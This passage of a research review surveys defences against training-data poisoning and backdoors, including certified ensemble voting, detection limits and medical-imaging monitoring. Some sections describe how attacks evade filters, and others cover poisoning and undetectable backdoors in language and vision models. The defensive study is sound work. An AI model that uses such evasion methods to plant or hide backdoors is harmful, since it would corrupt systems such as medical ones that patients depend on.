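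Deep k-NN judges each sample by its neighbours. *Bullseye Polytope* points out that an attacker could therefore add more poisons near the existing ones, so that they become one another's neighbours. A larger $k$ would counter this but remove more clean samples. The paper's experiments assume that the attacker does not know about the defence.

SAGE has a similar problem, because it relies on the remaining poisons resembling the confirmed ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack. Keeping the similarity network secret would not prevent this. Yang and colleagues argue that evading EPIc would require clusters of harmful poisons, which take a lot of computation to create and may work less well. Their argument is plausible, but they leave one way of creating such clusters to future work.

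Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their method against an attacker who optimised the poison to evade it. The attacker knew some of the system's details, but not the random choices made during training. This test makes their evidence on evasion the strongest of the four, although they designed both the attack and the defence.

### Poisoned text

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a poisoning attack on language models that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including filters given a description of the attack. The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples.

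The paper's title originally called data-level defences "insufficient", but the version of 7 October 2026 says only that poisoning "can survive" them. The new title fits the evidence better, because the same kinds of filter caught every poisoned sample in several simpler attacks. The result still shows that a filtered dataset can't be assumed safe. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern that the filters missed.

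## What can be proved about detection and voting

A proof can cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while an experiment covers only the attacks someone thought to run. The most useful proofs about poisoned training data concern voting. They guarantee that no attack within the limit would change a prediction, but they don't identify any poisoned sample. Most proofs about detection establish limits on what a defender can do.

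### Why a clear majority survives some poison

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, derive their guarantee from a simple way of training an ensemble, usually shortened to DPA:

1. Compute a number from each sample's contents, and use it to assign the sample to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train one member on each part, with a procedure that always produces the same model from the same samples.
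3. Let the members vote on a new input, and predict the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, predict the one with the smaller index in a fixed numbering of the classes.

If an attacker inserts or removes one training sample, the other samples stay in their parts, so only one member's training data change. At worst, that member switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After $r$ insertions or removals, a lead of $g$ votes is still at least $g - 2r$.

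The prediction therefore stands as long as $g - 2r$ is positive, or is zero and the leader wins ties. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the leading class $c$, the number of insertions and removals that the prediction is certain to survive is

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ equals 1 if the rival class has the smaller index, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The floor brackets mean rounding down, and the resulting number is the prediction's certificate. The proof makes no assumption about what the inserted samples look like or how the attacker chose them.

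Suppose 40 of 50 members classify a patient's film as pneumonia and 10 as normal, a lead of 30 votes. If pneumonia has the smaller index, the certificate is 15, because 15 switched votes would produce a 25–25 tie that pneumonia wins. If "normal" has the smaller index, it would win that tie, so the certificate is 14.

These figures are for inserted or removed films. Altering a film counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts a new version, which may be assigned to a different part. The result of the 40-to-10 vote is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only for up to 7 altered films, whichever class wins ties.

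The attacker in the X-ray example altered 250 films. Even a unanimous vote of 50 members is certified against at most 25 insertions or 12 alterations. If the defender splits the archive by the films' contents, the guarantee does not cover this attack, although the members may still vote correctly. Certifying a prediction against 250 altered films would take a unanimous vote of at least 1,000 members, with about 1,000 films each.

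If the archive is split so that each hospital's films train only one member, the same derivation applies with hospitals in place of films. The 250 altered films all come from one hospital and so affect one member, which at worst changes a 40-to-10 vote to 39 to 11. The prediction would stay the same even if any 15 hospitals were completely corrupted, or any 14 if the tie rule favours the other class. This guarantee depends on accurate provenance records, and it no longer holds if the attacker spreads the altered films across all 50 hospitals.

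The defender sees only the votes of members trained on the archive as it arrived, which may already contain poison. The certificate still holds because the theorem compares any two training sets. If the members trained on the poisoned archive vote 40 to 10, and the amount of poison is within the certified limit, members trained on the clean archive would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong. The vote also doesn't locate the poison, since the ten dissenting members may have trained on altered films or may have misread a difficult film.

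The proof requires that an attacker cannot influence anything the members share. Levine and Feizi found that the training code they adapted violated this slightly, because it normalised each part's images using constants computed from the whole training set. A single poisoned image could have changed those constants and so affected every member. They recomputed the constants separately for each part, and also sorted the samples and fixed the random seeds. If the members share a pretrained network, the guarantee holds only if the attacker could not poison that network's training data.

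The certificate also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not work on models trained without any poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this condition explicitly. If a white square happens to cover the only visible sign of pneumonia, members trained without poison may also classify the X-ray as normal, and the certificate would then protect the wrong answer.

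### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Each member trains on only $1/k$ of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or removals for which the ensemble still certifies correct predictions on half the test images.

| Dataset | Members | Samples per member | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes for half the test images |
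|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to learn that 20 images per member are enough for an accurate vote. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble certifies half the test images against only nine changes among 50,000 training images. Its accuracy is 70%, while undefended networks in the clean-label tests reached about 95%. Adding members lowers both the number of changes certified and the accuracy, because the members become less accurate and agree less often, although a larger ensemble can in principle have a larger lead in votes. With 1,000 members, the vote is right less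 than half the time even without poison.

The X-ray members would have 20,000 films each, so they might lose less accuracy than the CIFAR-10 members did. These experiments don't settle that.

Guarantees are much easier to obtain if the attacker can change labels but not images. All members can then learn general features from every image without labels, and only the labels need to be split among them. The defender assigns images to parts without looking at the labels, so a flipped label affects only one member and counts as one change. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 members certified half the test images against 392 flipped labels, with 89% accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover the X-ray attack, which also paints squares on the images.

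*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the general trade-off is close to unavoidable. It conjectures that if a learner needs $n$ clean samples to classify an input correctly, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned samples in a training set of $N$. If this is right, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its members use the most data-efficient learner. For a million X-rays, the limit would be around 50 poisoned films if a good classifier needs 20,000 films, and around 500 if it needs 2,000. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because the constant factor matters a lot at this scale.

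### Stronger certificates

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned sample reaches a member that votes for the leading class. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) relax this assumption in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into $kd$ small pieces and give each piece to $d$ of $kd$ members, so each member still trains on $1/k$ of the data. A poisoned sample reaches a fixed group of $d$ members. Some of them may already vote for the runner-up, and poisoning those gains the attacker nothing, so the certificate can assume less than the worst-case damage from each sample. Ordinary accuracy hardly changes, but training takes $d$ times as much compute.

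*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) has the members vote in two rounds. The first round finds the two most popular classes. In the second, every member votes for whichever of those two it scores higher, even if its first choice was another class. This usually widens the winner's lead. The certificate is harder to compute, because an attacker can also eliminate the leader in the first round or replace the runner-up with a stronger opponent. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the amount of poisoning each attack needs and use the smallest bound for the certificate.

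The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the given size. Each method divides the data so that each member trains on one fiftieth of it. The "boosted" version replaces each member with the average of 16 networks trained on the same part.

| Method | Training cost | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
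| DPA | 1 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 16 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 16 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 37.1% | 22.1% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 16 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

These are modest gains for 16 times the compute. A run-off requires no extra training, and Rezaei and colleagues report that plain DPA with a run-off beats Finite Aggregation at 15 or more changes, even when Finite Aggregation uses 32 times as much training. They also report a much larger result for boosted DPA with 32 networks per part, which certifies 47.6% of images against 20 changes. Some caution is warranted because, on traffic signs, the same increase from 16 to 32 networks raised the share certified against 20 changes by less than half a percentage point.

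A run-off would do nothing for a classifier that only chooses between "normal" and "pneumonia". With two classes, the second round repeats the first.

All these percentages are also calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisons for each test image. A single poisoned training set would usually do less damage. Wang and colleagues checked this for one insertion or removal. With plain DPA and 50 parts, 67.9% of test images were individually certified, but no single insertion or removal could have lowered overall accuracy below 68.8%.

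A strong certificate may not need so many members. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one flipped label is enough to change a member's vote. They calculate how many flips each member can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the whole vote. Suppose that in the 40-to-10 example the leader wins ties and each of its supporters needs five flipped labels to change its vote. The attacker must change 16 votes, which takes 80 flips, so the prediction survives 79 flips instead of 15. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than the older method did with 1,000 parts. The calculation is exact only for idealised, infinitely wide networks, and it does not cover altered images.

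Networks of linked items are harder to split, because dividing the data also cuts links that the ensemble members need. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to such networks. With 100 parts, accuracy fell to just over 20%, but predicting the missing links restored it to between 70% and 80% in most cases. When the attacker could change both labels and links on the smaller datasets, the practical limit was about 10 parts, and almost no prediction was certified against even one change.

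An ensemble can also do better in practice than its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a known attack that poisoned 10% of the human-preference data used to fine-tune a small language model. In the worst case tested, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against a single model and about 2% of the time against a 20-member ensemble. These figures are for one attack and don't guarantee similar protection against others.

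### Why a detector needs assumptions about the data

Unlike voting, detection requires identifying which samples are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues show that without information about how the data are structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. They argue that the data alone are therefore not always enough to identify the poisoned samples.

In an invented example, a screening clinic stamps a white square on every film of a healthy volunteer. An attacker could create exactly the same files by putting the square on pictures of healthy chests to teach the model that it means "normal". A detector that receives only the files must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, regardless of its computing power or the size of the ensemble.

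Similarly, finding a trigger in a trained model does not prove that somebody poisoned its training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched models trained on clean data and found small patches that worked like triggers.

The conclusion rules out only a detector that works on every possible dataset without assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues' detector has a guarantee if the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A held-out vote assumes that members trained on other sources have learned the correct labels. Provenance can also supply the missing information, as when an investigator calls the clinic and learns whether it stamps its films.

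DPA's guarantee holds in both worlds, so it does not conflict with this argument. It limits how much a given number of films can change a prediction, whether or not those films are poisoned.

### Poison designed to pass a filter

Even a reasonable assumption about poison can fail once the attacker knows it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked filters that remove outliers, such as points far from the centre of their class, far from their neighbours or with unusually high loss. Among the points that the filter would accept, they searched for those that would raise the model's error most. They also placed poisoned points close together, so that each had neighbours that made it look ordinary.

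Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that didn't account for the filters failed. These experiments don't prove that filtering must fail. They tested simple classifiers and attacks on overall accuracy, so they don't establish that the same method would get a backdoor past an ensemble. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite the failure of defences under adaptive attacks as a reason to seek certificates.

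### When the attacker trains the model

A hospital that buys a finished classifier faces a different attacker, who controls the whole training process and not just some of the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test based on querying the model can distinguish it from the original. For some simple types of network, this holds even if the tester can inspect every parameter.

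Somebody with the backdoor's secret key can change the classification of almost any input by making a tiny change to the input, but nobody else can efficiently use the backdoor to find such a change. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed algorithm does not rule out the backdoor, because the trainer can hide it in the random numbers that the algorithm uses.

This theorem matters for the purchased classifiers and pretrained networks that an ensemble might use. If all 50 members start from one maliciously trained network, inspecting that network may reveal nothing. The theorem does not apply to the 250 altered films, because the research group trains its own model without the attacker's involvement.

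In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a game to study when a defender can do better. The attacker starts with an honest model, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and changes the model's answer on it. The changed model may differ from the honest one on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender then receives a model and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

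If the honest model is of a kind that the defender can learn efficiently from examples, there is a simple strategy:

1. Draw a sample of ordinary inputs.
2. Label them with the suspect model.
3. Train a new model on those labels.
4. Flag the incoming input if the two models disagree on it.

Suppose the backdoor affects at most one ordinary input in a million. The chance that any of 10,000 sampled inputs reveals the backdoor behaviour to the new model is at most 1%, so the new model almost certainly learns only the honest behaviour. It will then probably disagree with the suspect model when the trigger is present.

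A defender with unlimited computing power can win if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension measures how flexible the models are, and is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The proof uses a vote among several learned models. Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that, with realistic computing power, defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small programs. They also found that defence is easier than learning for decision trees of limited size.

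The theorem depends on the trigger being random, because a random trigger is a typical input, on which the newly learned model is likely to be right. A film with a painted white square is not a typical film, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the X-ray attack. Comparing a suspect model with one the defender has trained is still sensible there, but the defender would have to test whether it works.

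### A test that claims provable detection

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make a seemingly opposite claim, that an attack which works well enough must be detectable. Their Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data.

It relies on conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single label. For each possible label $y$ of an input $x$, the defender calculates how badly the pair fits the model and compares it with $n$ known samples:

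$$p(x, y) = \frac{\text{number of samples that fit no better than } (x, y)}{n + 1}$$

The count includes the pair $(x,y)$ itself. The prediction set contains every label whose $p$ is above a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the known samples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the set omits the true label with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

The test computes one set with each model and flags the input if the two sets have no label in common. These invented values are for a pneumonia film with a white square:

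| Label | $p$ with the clean model | $p$ with the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.70 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the clean model's set contains only "pneumonia" and the suspect model's set only "normal", so the test flags the film.

Much of the guarantee comes from the definition of an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if the clean model's set excludes the attacker's label and the suspect model's set contains only that label. The two sets then cannot overlap, so the test must flag the input. An attack that leaves two labels in the suspect model's set does not meet this definition, though it might still harm a patient.

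The statistical part of the argument limits false alarms. When the input and both datasets are clean, each set omits the true label with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Both sets therefore contain it with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so the test raises a false alarm at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time. Esfandiari and colleagues state a slightly lower limit, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$, by assuming that the two comparisons are independent. That assumption is hard to justify when both comparisons involve the same input, but it only lowers the limit from 10% to 9.75% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Either limit would allow about 100,000 false alarms in the X-ray archive.

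The measured error rates were much lower. For a patch backdoor in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the test missed 1.4% of 500 poisoned images and flagged 1.6% of 500 clean ones. With 0.01% poisoned, it missed 6.4% and raised no false alarms. The 0.01% setting is less like the X-ray attack than it seems, because the researchers poisoned a new random selection of images on every pass. Five images per pass could add up to 1,000 different ones over 200 passes.

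They also tested gradient matching, a clean-label attack, using 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. The test missed 9% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3%. They ran it here on the images that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify. Flagging one of those images can prevent a wrong prediction, but it does not identify the altered training images.

The main practical obstacle is that the test needs clean data. In the experiments, the clean dataset was the suspect dataset before the attack, so a defender who had it could find every altered image by comparing file hashes, without training a model. The theory does not require a matching copy, and the test would be more useful to a hospital with a trusted older archive and a new, untrusted delivery of data. But Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data a defender needs. Their definition also excludes attacks that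 add new samples instead of altering existing ones.

The test does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues' result, because the clean data give the defender information that the impossibility argument assumes is missing. If the screening clinic has always stamped squares on its healthy volunteers' films, a trusted older archive will contain them and both models will learn them, but if the squares are new, only the suspect model will. The test is also consistent with the result on undetectable backdoors, because here the defender trains both models and the attacker controls only the data.

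Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in a hospital. If the clinic started using its stamp last month for legitimate reasons, the older archive would not contain it, and the two models could disagree just as they would after an attack.

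## What has been tested on medical data

Most tests of ensemble disagreement on medical images have looked for new diseases or unreliable predictions. Nobody planted these cases, so the results don't give a detection rate for poisoned data, but they give some idea of how well disagreement separates unusual medical cases from ordinary ones, which a held-out vote also has to do.

### Finding diseases missing from the training data

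A classifier assigns every X-ray to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the patient's disease was not in the training data. Tifrea, Stavarache and Yang explain in *Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* why an ordinary ensemble often fails to detect these cases. The ensemble's members are trained on the same labelled images and differ only in their random starting parameters and other chance effects of training. They often become similar classifiers, so they give the same wrong answer for a new disease that resembles a known one.

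Their method, ERD, makes the members disagree on purpose. It uses a labelled training set and an unlabelled batch that may contain the new disease, such as all of a hospital's films from the past week:

1. Train a network on the labelled set.
2. Make several copies and choose a different class for each.
3. Continue training each copy on the labelled set plus the whole unlabelled batch, with its chosen class as the label for every image in the batch.
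4. Stop before the copy's accuracy on a separate set of labelled images starts to fall.
5. Flag the images on which the copies disagree most with one another.

Suppose one copy is trained with the whole batch labelled "healthy" and another with the whole batch labelled "unhealthy". For a familiar pneumonia film, the labelled set has many similar films marked "unhealthy". These contradict the false "healthy" label, and training stops before the first copy memorises it, so both copies still predict "unhealthy". A film of a new disease has fewer close matches in the labelled set, so each copy can learn the label it was given, and the two disagree.

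With $K$ members, the disagreement score for image $x$ is

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \frac{1}{2}\,\|f_i(x) - f_j(x)\|_1$$

where $f_i(x)$ is member $i$'s list of class probabilities. A common alternative is to average the members' probabilities and compute the entropy of the average, but this loses information. If one member gives "healthy" a probability of 95% and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%. It is also 50% if both members are simply unsure. The entropy is the same in both cases, while $D(x)$ is 0.90 in the first and 0 in the second.

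The table shows how well ERD detected new diseases, measured by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. ERD++ is a version that trains for longer and starts from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

| Images | Best of four existing methods | ERD | ERD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, side view | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Chest X-rays, front view | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
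| Retinal images | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

ERD did very well on retinal images and failed completely on front-view chest X-rays. Tifrea and colleagues report an average of 0.91 for ERD++ against 0.85 for the best existing method, but that average includes much easier tasks, such as telling X-rays from ordinary photographs. They suggest that more detailed labels might help, because these data were labelled only "healthy" or "unhealthy", which limited the ensemble to two members.

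The comparison between ERD and ordinary ensembles comes from standard image sets. In one test, five of CIFAR-10's ten classes were known and the other five were new. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new images, an ordinary ensemble also wrongly flagged 61% of the familiar ones. ERD did clearly better but still flagged 30% of them.

ERD also depends on the labelled set being clean. If that set already contains the altered films from the X-ray example, a new film with the square will resemble them, and the copies will probably agree that it is normal.

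### Flagging poor outlines of kidney tumours

Segmentation models outline an organ or tumour on a scan. In *AI in the Loop*, Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023) tested whether disagreement among five such models could identify bad outlines without a correct one for comparison. They had 350 CT scans and 350 MR scans of kidney tumours, and kept 50 of each for testing. For each type of scan, they trained the five models by five-fold cross-validation, each on a different four-fifths of the training data.

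They compared the models' outlines in pairs, using the Dice score:

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels score 0.80. Five models give ten pairs, and the researchers flagged a scan if the median of the ten scores was below a threshold. They took the thresholds, 0.90 for CT and 0.825 for MR, from published figures on how closely human experts agree.

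The next table shows how closely the ensemble's final outline matched an expert's. The outside CT scans came from a public dataset with smaller tumours and different timing of the contrast dye.

| Test | Scans flagged | Mean Dice, all scans | Mean Dice, flagged | Mean Dice, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 8 of 50 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| MR | 8 of 50 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Outside CT | 122 of 300 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

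The flagged outlines were much worse than the others, so disagreement was a useful warning. The scores in the last column are higher because the method leaves out bad outlines, not because it corrects them. A person would have had to check 41% of the outside scans. Flagging a scan only when the similarity between even its two closest outlines fell below the threshold reduced this to 74 scans, but the mean score of the unflagged scans dropped to 0.85.

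Gottlich and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on poor data can make a bad prediction with high certainty. This limitation is crucial for poisoning because, with a random cross-validation split, each of the five models would train on most of the altered scans.

In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) compared cross-validation ensembles with "deep ensembles", in which every member trains on all the data and only the randomness of training differs. They tested five-member ensembles of each kind on three datasets of MRI scans, CT scans and retinal photographs. To measure how well disagreement identified bad segmentations, they removed the cases where members disagreed most first and tracked the average error in the rest. The deep ensembles scored 9.3, 4.4 and 5.5 on the three datasets, and the cross-validation ensembles scored 9.7, 4.6 and 5.7 (lower is better).

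Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for finding failures, but the differences in failure detection are small and none was statistically significant. The evidence that deep ensembles give better-calibrated probabilities is stronger. However, a deep ensemble is the worst arrangement for defending against poisoned data, because every member trains on every poisoned sample. A hospital that chose a deep ensemble to catch everyday failures could therefore make poisoned data harder to find.

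### Deliberately poisoned medical data

Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, tested poisoning attacks on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. Their defence monitors several measures of the models' accuracy for unusual changes. It does not check whether the models disagree on individual samples. Monitoring accuracy can work against an attack that makes a model generally worse, but not against a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

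In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, targeting some medical concepts and leaving others alone as controls. Models trained on the altered data could harm patients. A tiny share of such a large collection can still be a lot of text, so the result does not mean that a few hundred documents would be enough to have this effect.

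Their defence checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. If a model recommends a drug for a disease and the graph does not link them, the check can flag the answer. This is not an ensemble, and it does not identify the poisoned documents. Its advantage over comparing several language models is that the graph's facts do not come from the model's training text, whereas the models may all have learned from the same false web pages. It would be of little use for the X-ray classifier, because a list of medical facts cannot establish whether a particular film shows pneumonia.

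None of these studies tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members can find deliberately poisoned medical data.

### An influential estimate of the danger

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical system and that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to notice. They selected 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight hypothetical attacks, but did not attack any system themselves.

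| Hypothetical target | Assumed attack | Estimated time to detection | Researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | 250–300 images in a million | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises on medication | 100–200 false feedback examples among 1,000–5,000 | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Fake feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology classifier trained jointly by several hospitals | Poisoned updates from one hospital | More than 1 year | Medium |
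| Systems trained on medical records | Visits by 200–500 fake patients | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | 500–1,000 altered records among more than 100,000 | 3–5 years | Low |
| Allocation of intensive care in a crisis | 300–500 altered records | More than 1 year | Low |
| Pretrained model sold to many hospitals | 1,000–2,000 poisoned samples | More than 1 year | Medium |

The paper's times to detection are estimates that it attributes to "expert judgment", informed by the published experiments. None comes from a documented incident. Only two of the eight estimates match the headline figure of 6 to 12 months, and elsewhere the paper gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass ordinary validation. The estimates may be reasonable for planning, but a hospital should not treat them as observed delays.

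The researchers define high confidence as direct support from experiments relevant to health care, and none of their scenarios receive that rating. Medium confidence means support from similar studies in other fields, and low confidence means extrapolation with a lot of uncertainty.

The claim about 100 to 500 samples has better support, but mostly for language models. That support includes the study that planted a backdoor with 250 non-medical documents. For images, Abtahi and colleagues state that poisoning a network takes about 200 to 400 samples, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. They cite BadNets, but the claim needs an experiment that uses the same attack at both sizes and finds the same threshold, and they report none.

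Another citation is clearly wrong or incomplete. The paper cites a 2018 article on "trojaning" neural networks for success rates of 65% to 85% in attacks on vision transformers, a type of image model that wasn't introduced until 2020. The paper lists more references in a supplement, so other evidence may exist, but the two imaging studies it cites by name are not enough to show that the size of a medical image set doesn't matter.

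Its explanation for the constant number is also incomplete. Over three to five passes through the data, 250 poisoned samples give a model 750 to 1,250 exposures, which the researchers say is enough to embed the backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data. But the model also sees every clean sample three to five times, so the repetition does not change the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. The absence of clean samples that contradict the false rule matters more, as in the example of the white square.

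This matters for the paper's scenario in which the model misses pneumonia in patients from a particular demographic group, because such a group appears throughout the clean data. If the group supplied a tenth of the million films, and a fifth of those showed pneumonia, the archive would contain about 20,000 correctly labelled pneumonia films from that group to contradict the 250 falsely labelled ones. This attack would probably need far more poisoned images than one that uses a white square as its trigger. Results from artificial triggers therefore do not justify assuming that 250 images would be enough.

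Abtahi and colleagues are also too pessimistic about detection when they call 250 poisoned samples in a million "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection". Incompatibility clustering found nearly all of 250 poisoned photographs among 50,000. It has not been shown to work as well when the poisoned share is a twentieth as large, but it would not necessarily fail. Abtahi and colleagues' first line of defence for medical imaging includes spectral signatures, which missed most of the poisoned photographs in the same test.

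### Monitoring a model in use

For ongoing protection, the paper proposes MEDLEY, which runs several different models on each patient's data and preserves their disagreements instead of combining their answers. For the pneumonia detector, the models would be the current version, the two previous versions, and products from other vendors. A radiologist would review cases where the models disagree, looking for patterns as well as individual errors.

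MEDLEY would first record how often the models disagree during normal operation. It would then look for three signs of poisoning:

- a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients;
- a cluster of disagreements in time that ordinary changes in practice do not explain;
- disagreement concentrated on one particular distinction, such as pneumonia against normal, instead of on difficult cases in general.

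Detection depends heavily on how the films are grouped. Suppose a hospital network reads 100,000 films a month, and the current and previous versions of its classifier normally disagree on 4% of them, or 4,000. An attacker adds the white square to 20 pneumonia films. Even if the versions disagree on all 20, the total rises by only 20, while chance often moves it by 60 or more. But if all 20 films come from a clinic that sends 500 a month, that clinic's disagreements would rise from about 20 to about 40, well outside its normal range. MEDLEY might therefore detect a concentrated attack and miss the same number of altered films spread across the network.

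All three signs also have innocent causes. A new scanner can produce a sudden cluster of disagreement at one clinic, and a revised definition of pneumonia can concentrate disagreement on one distinction. The paper cites a disagreement rate of about 3% to 5% among radiologists on expert panels, but this does not show how often MEDLEY's models would disagree. It lists the number of alerts, the false-positive rate and the amount of computing required as open questions, and describes MEDLEY as "unvalidated".

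*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, March 2026) describes a proof of concept in which more than 30 language models suggested possible diagnoses for 12 invented patient cases. The software labelled a diagnosis "primary" if at least 30% of the models suggested it, "alternative" at 10% to 29%, and "minority" below that. The aim was to keep unusual suggestions visible to a doctor.

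Agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%. A full run took minutes, which showed that software can coordinate this many models. The researchers say that the agreement figures do not measure diagnostic accuracy. The demonstration also gives no evidence about detecting poisoned data.

Some of the results suggest that agreement among models does not prove an answer is correct. In a case named for Wilson's disease, a disorder in which copper builds up in the body, 90% of the models agreed on post-traumatic stress disorder as the primary diagnosis. In a case named for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 95% agreed on heart failure. The diagnostic codes in both cases also included the named disease, so these may not have been complete misses. But if the case names give the intended diagnoses, many different models made the same wrong primary diagnosis.

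A model's country of origin also poorly predicted how it would differ from other models. European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever 2.0 times per model, compared with 5.6 for American models. These figures come from only a few European models and one invented case, but they are a reason to measure how models differ instead of assuming that models from different suppliers will give different opinions.

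### Comparing a model with its past

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for deciding whether a hospital should release an updated medical model and whether the model already in use is still safe. The system compares performance with fixed limits and checks whether new data differ from old data. All three people who wrote the MEDLEY proof of concept also worked on AEGIS, so its support for their idea is not independent.

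The researchers tested AEGIS on models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and on models that outline brain tumours. In the last round of the sepsis test, they added 25,000 records with corrupted labels and measurements. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model finds, fell from 82% to 43%. AEGIS rejected the new model because this was below the 65% minimum. It also issued an alarm about the model in use.

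This attack was easy to detect because the corrupted records made up 51% of the training data, about 2,000 times the share of altered films in the X-ray archive. AEGIS caught them through its limits on performance and on changes in the data, not through disagreement. But the area under the curve, a common measure, barely fell, from 0.919 in the previous round to 0.912, so a hospital that followed only that number could have missed a disastrous update.

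The researchers tested AEGIS's check for changed data on real data from patients at two hospitals, using 34 measurements. At the chosen threshold, the check flagged none of the 100-patient batches from the second hospital, 11% of the 200-patient batches and all of the 500-patient batches. It raised no false alarms on batches from the first hospital. The check can detect a new patient population if the batch is large enough, but a poisoned batch may not differ from clean data in this way.

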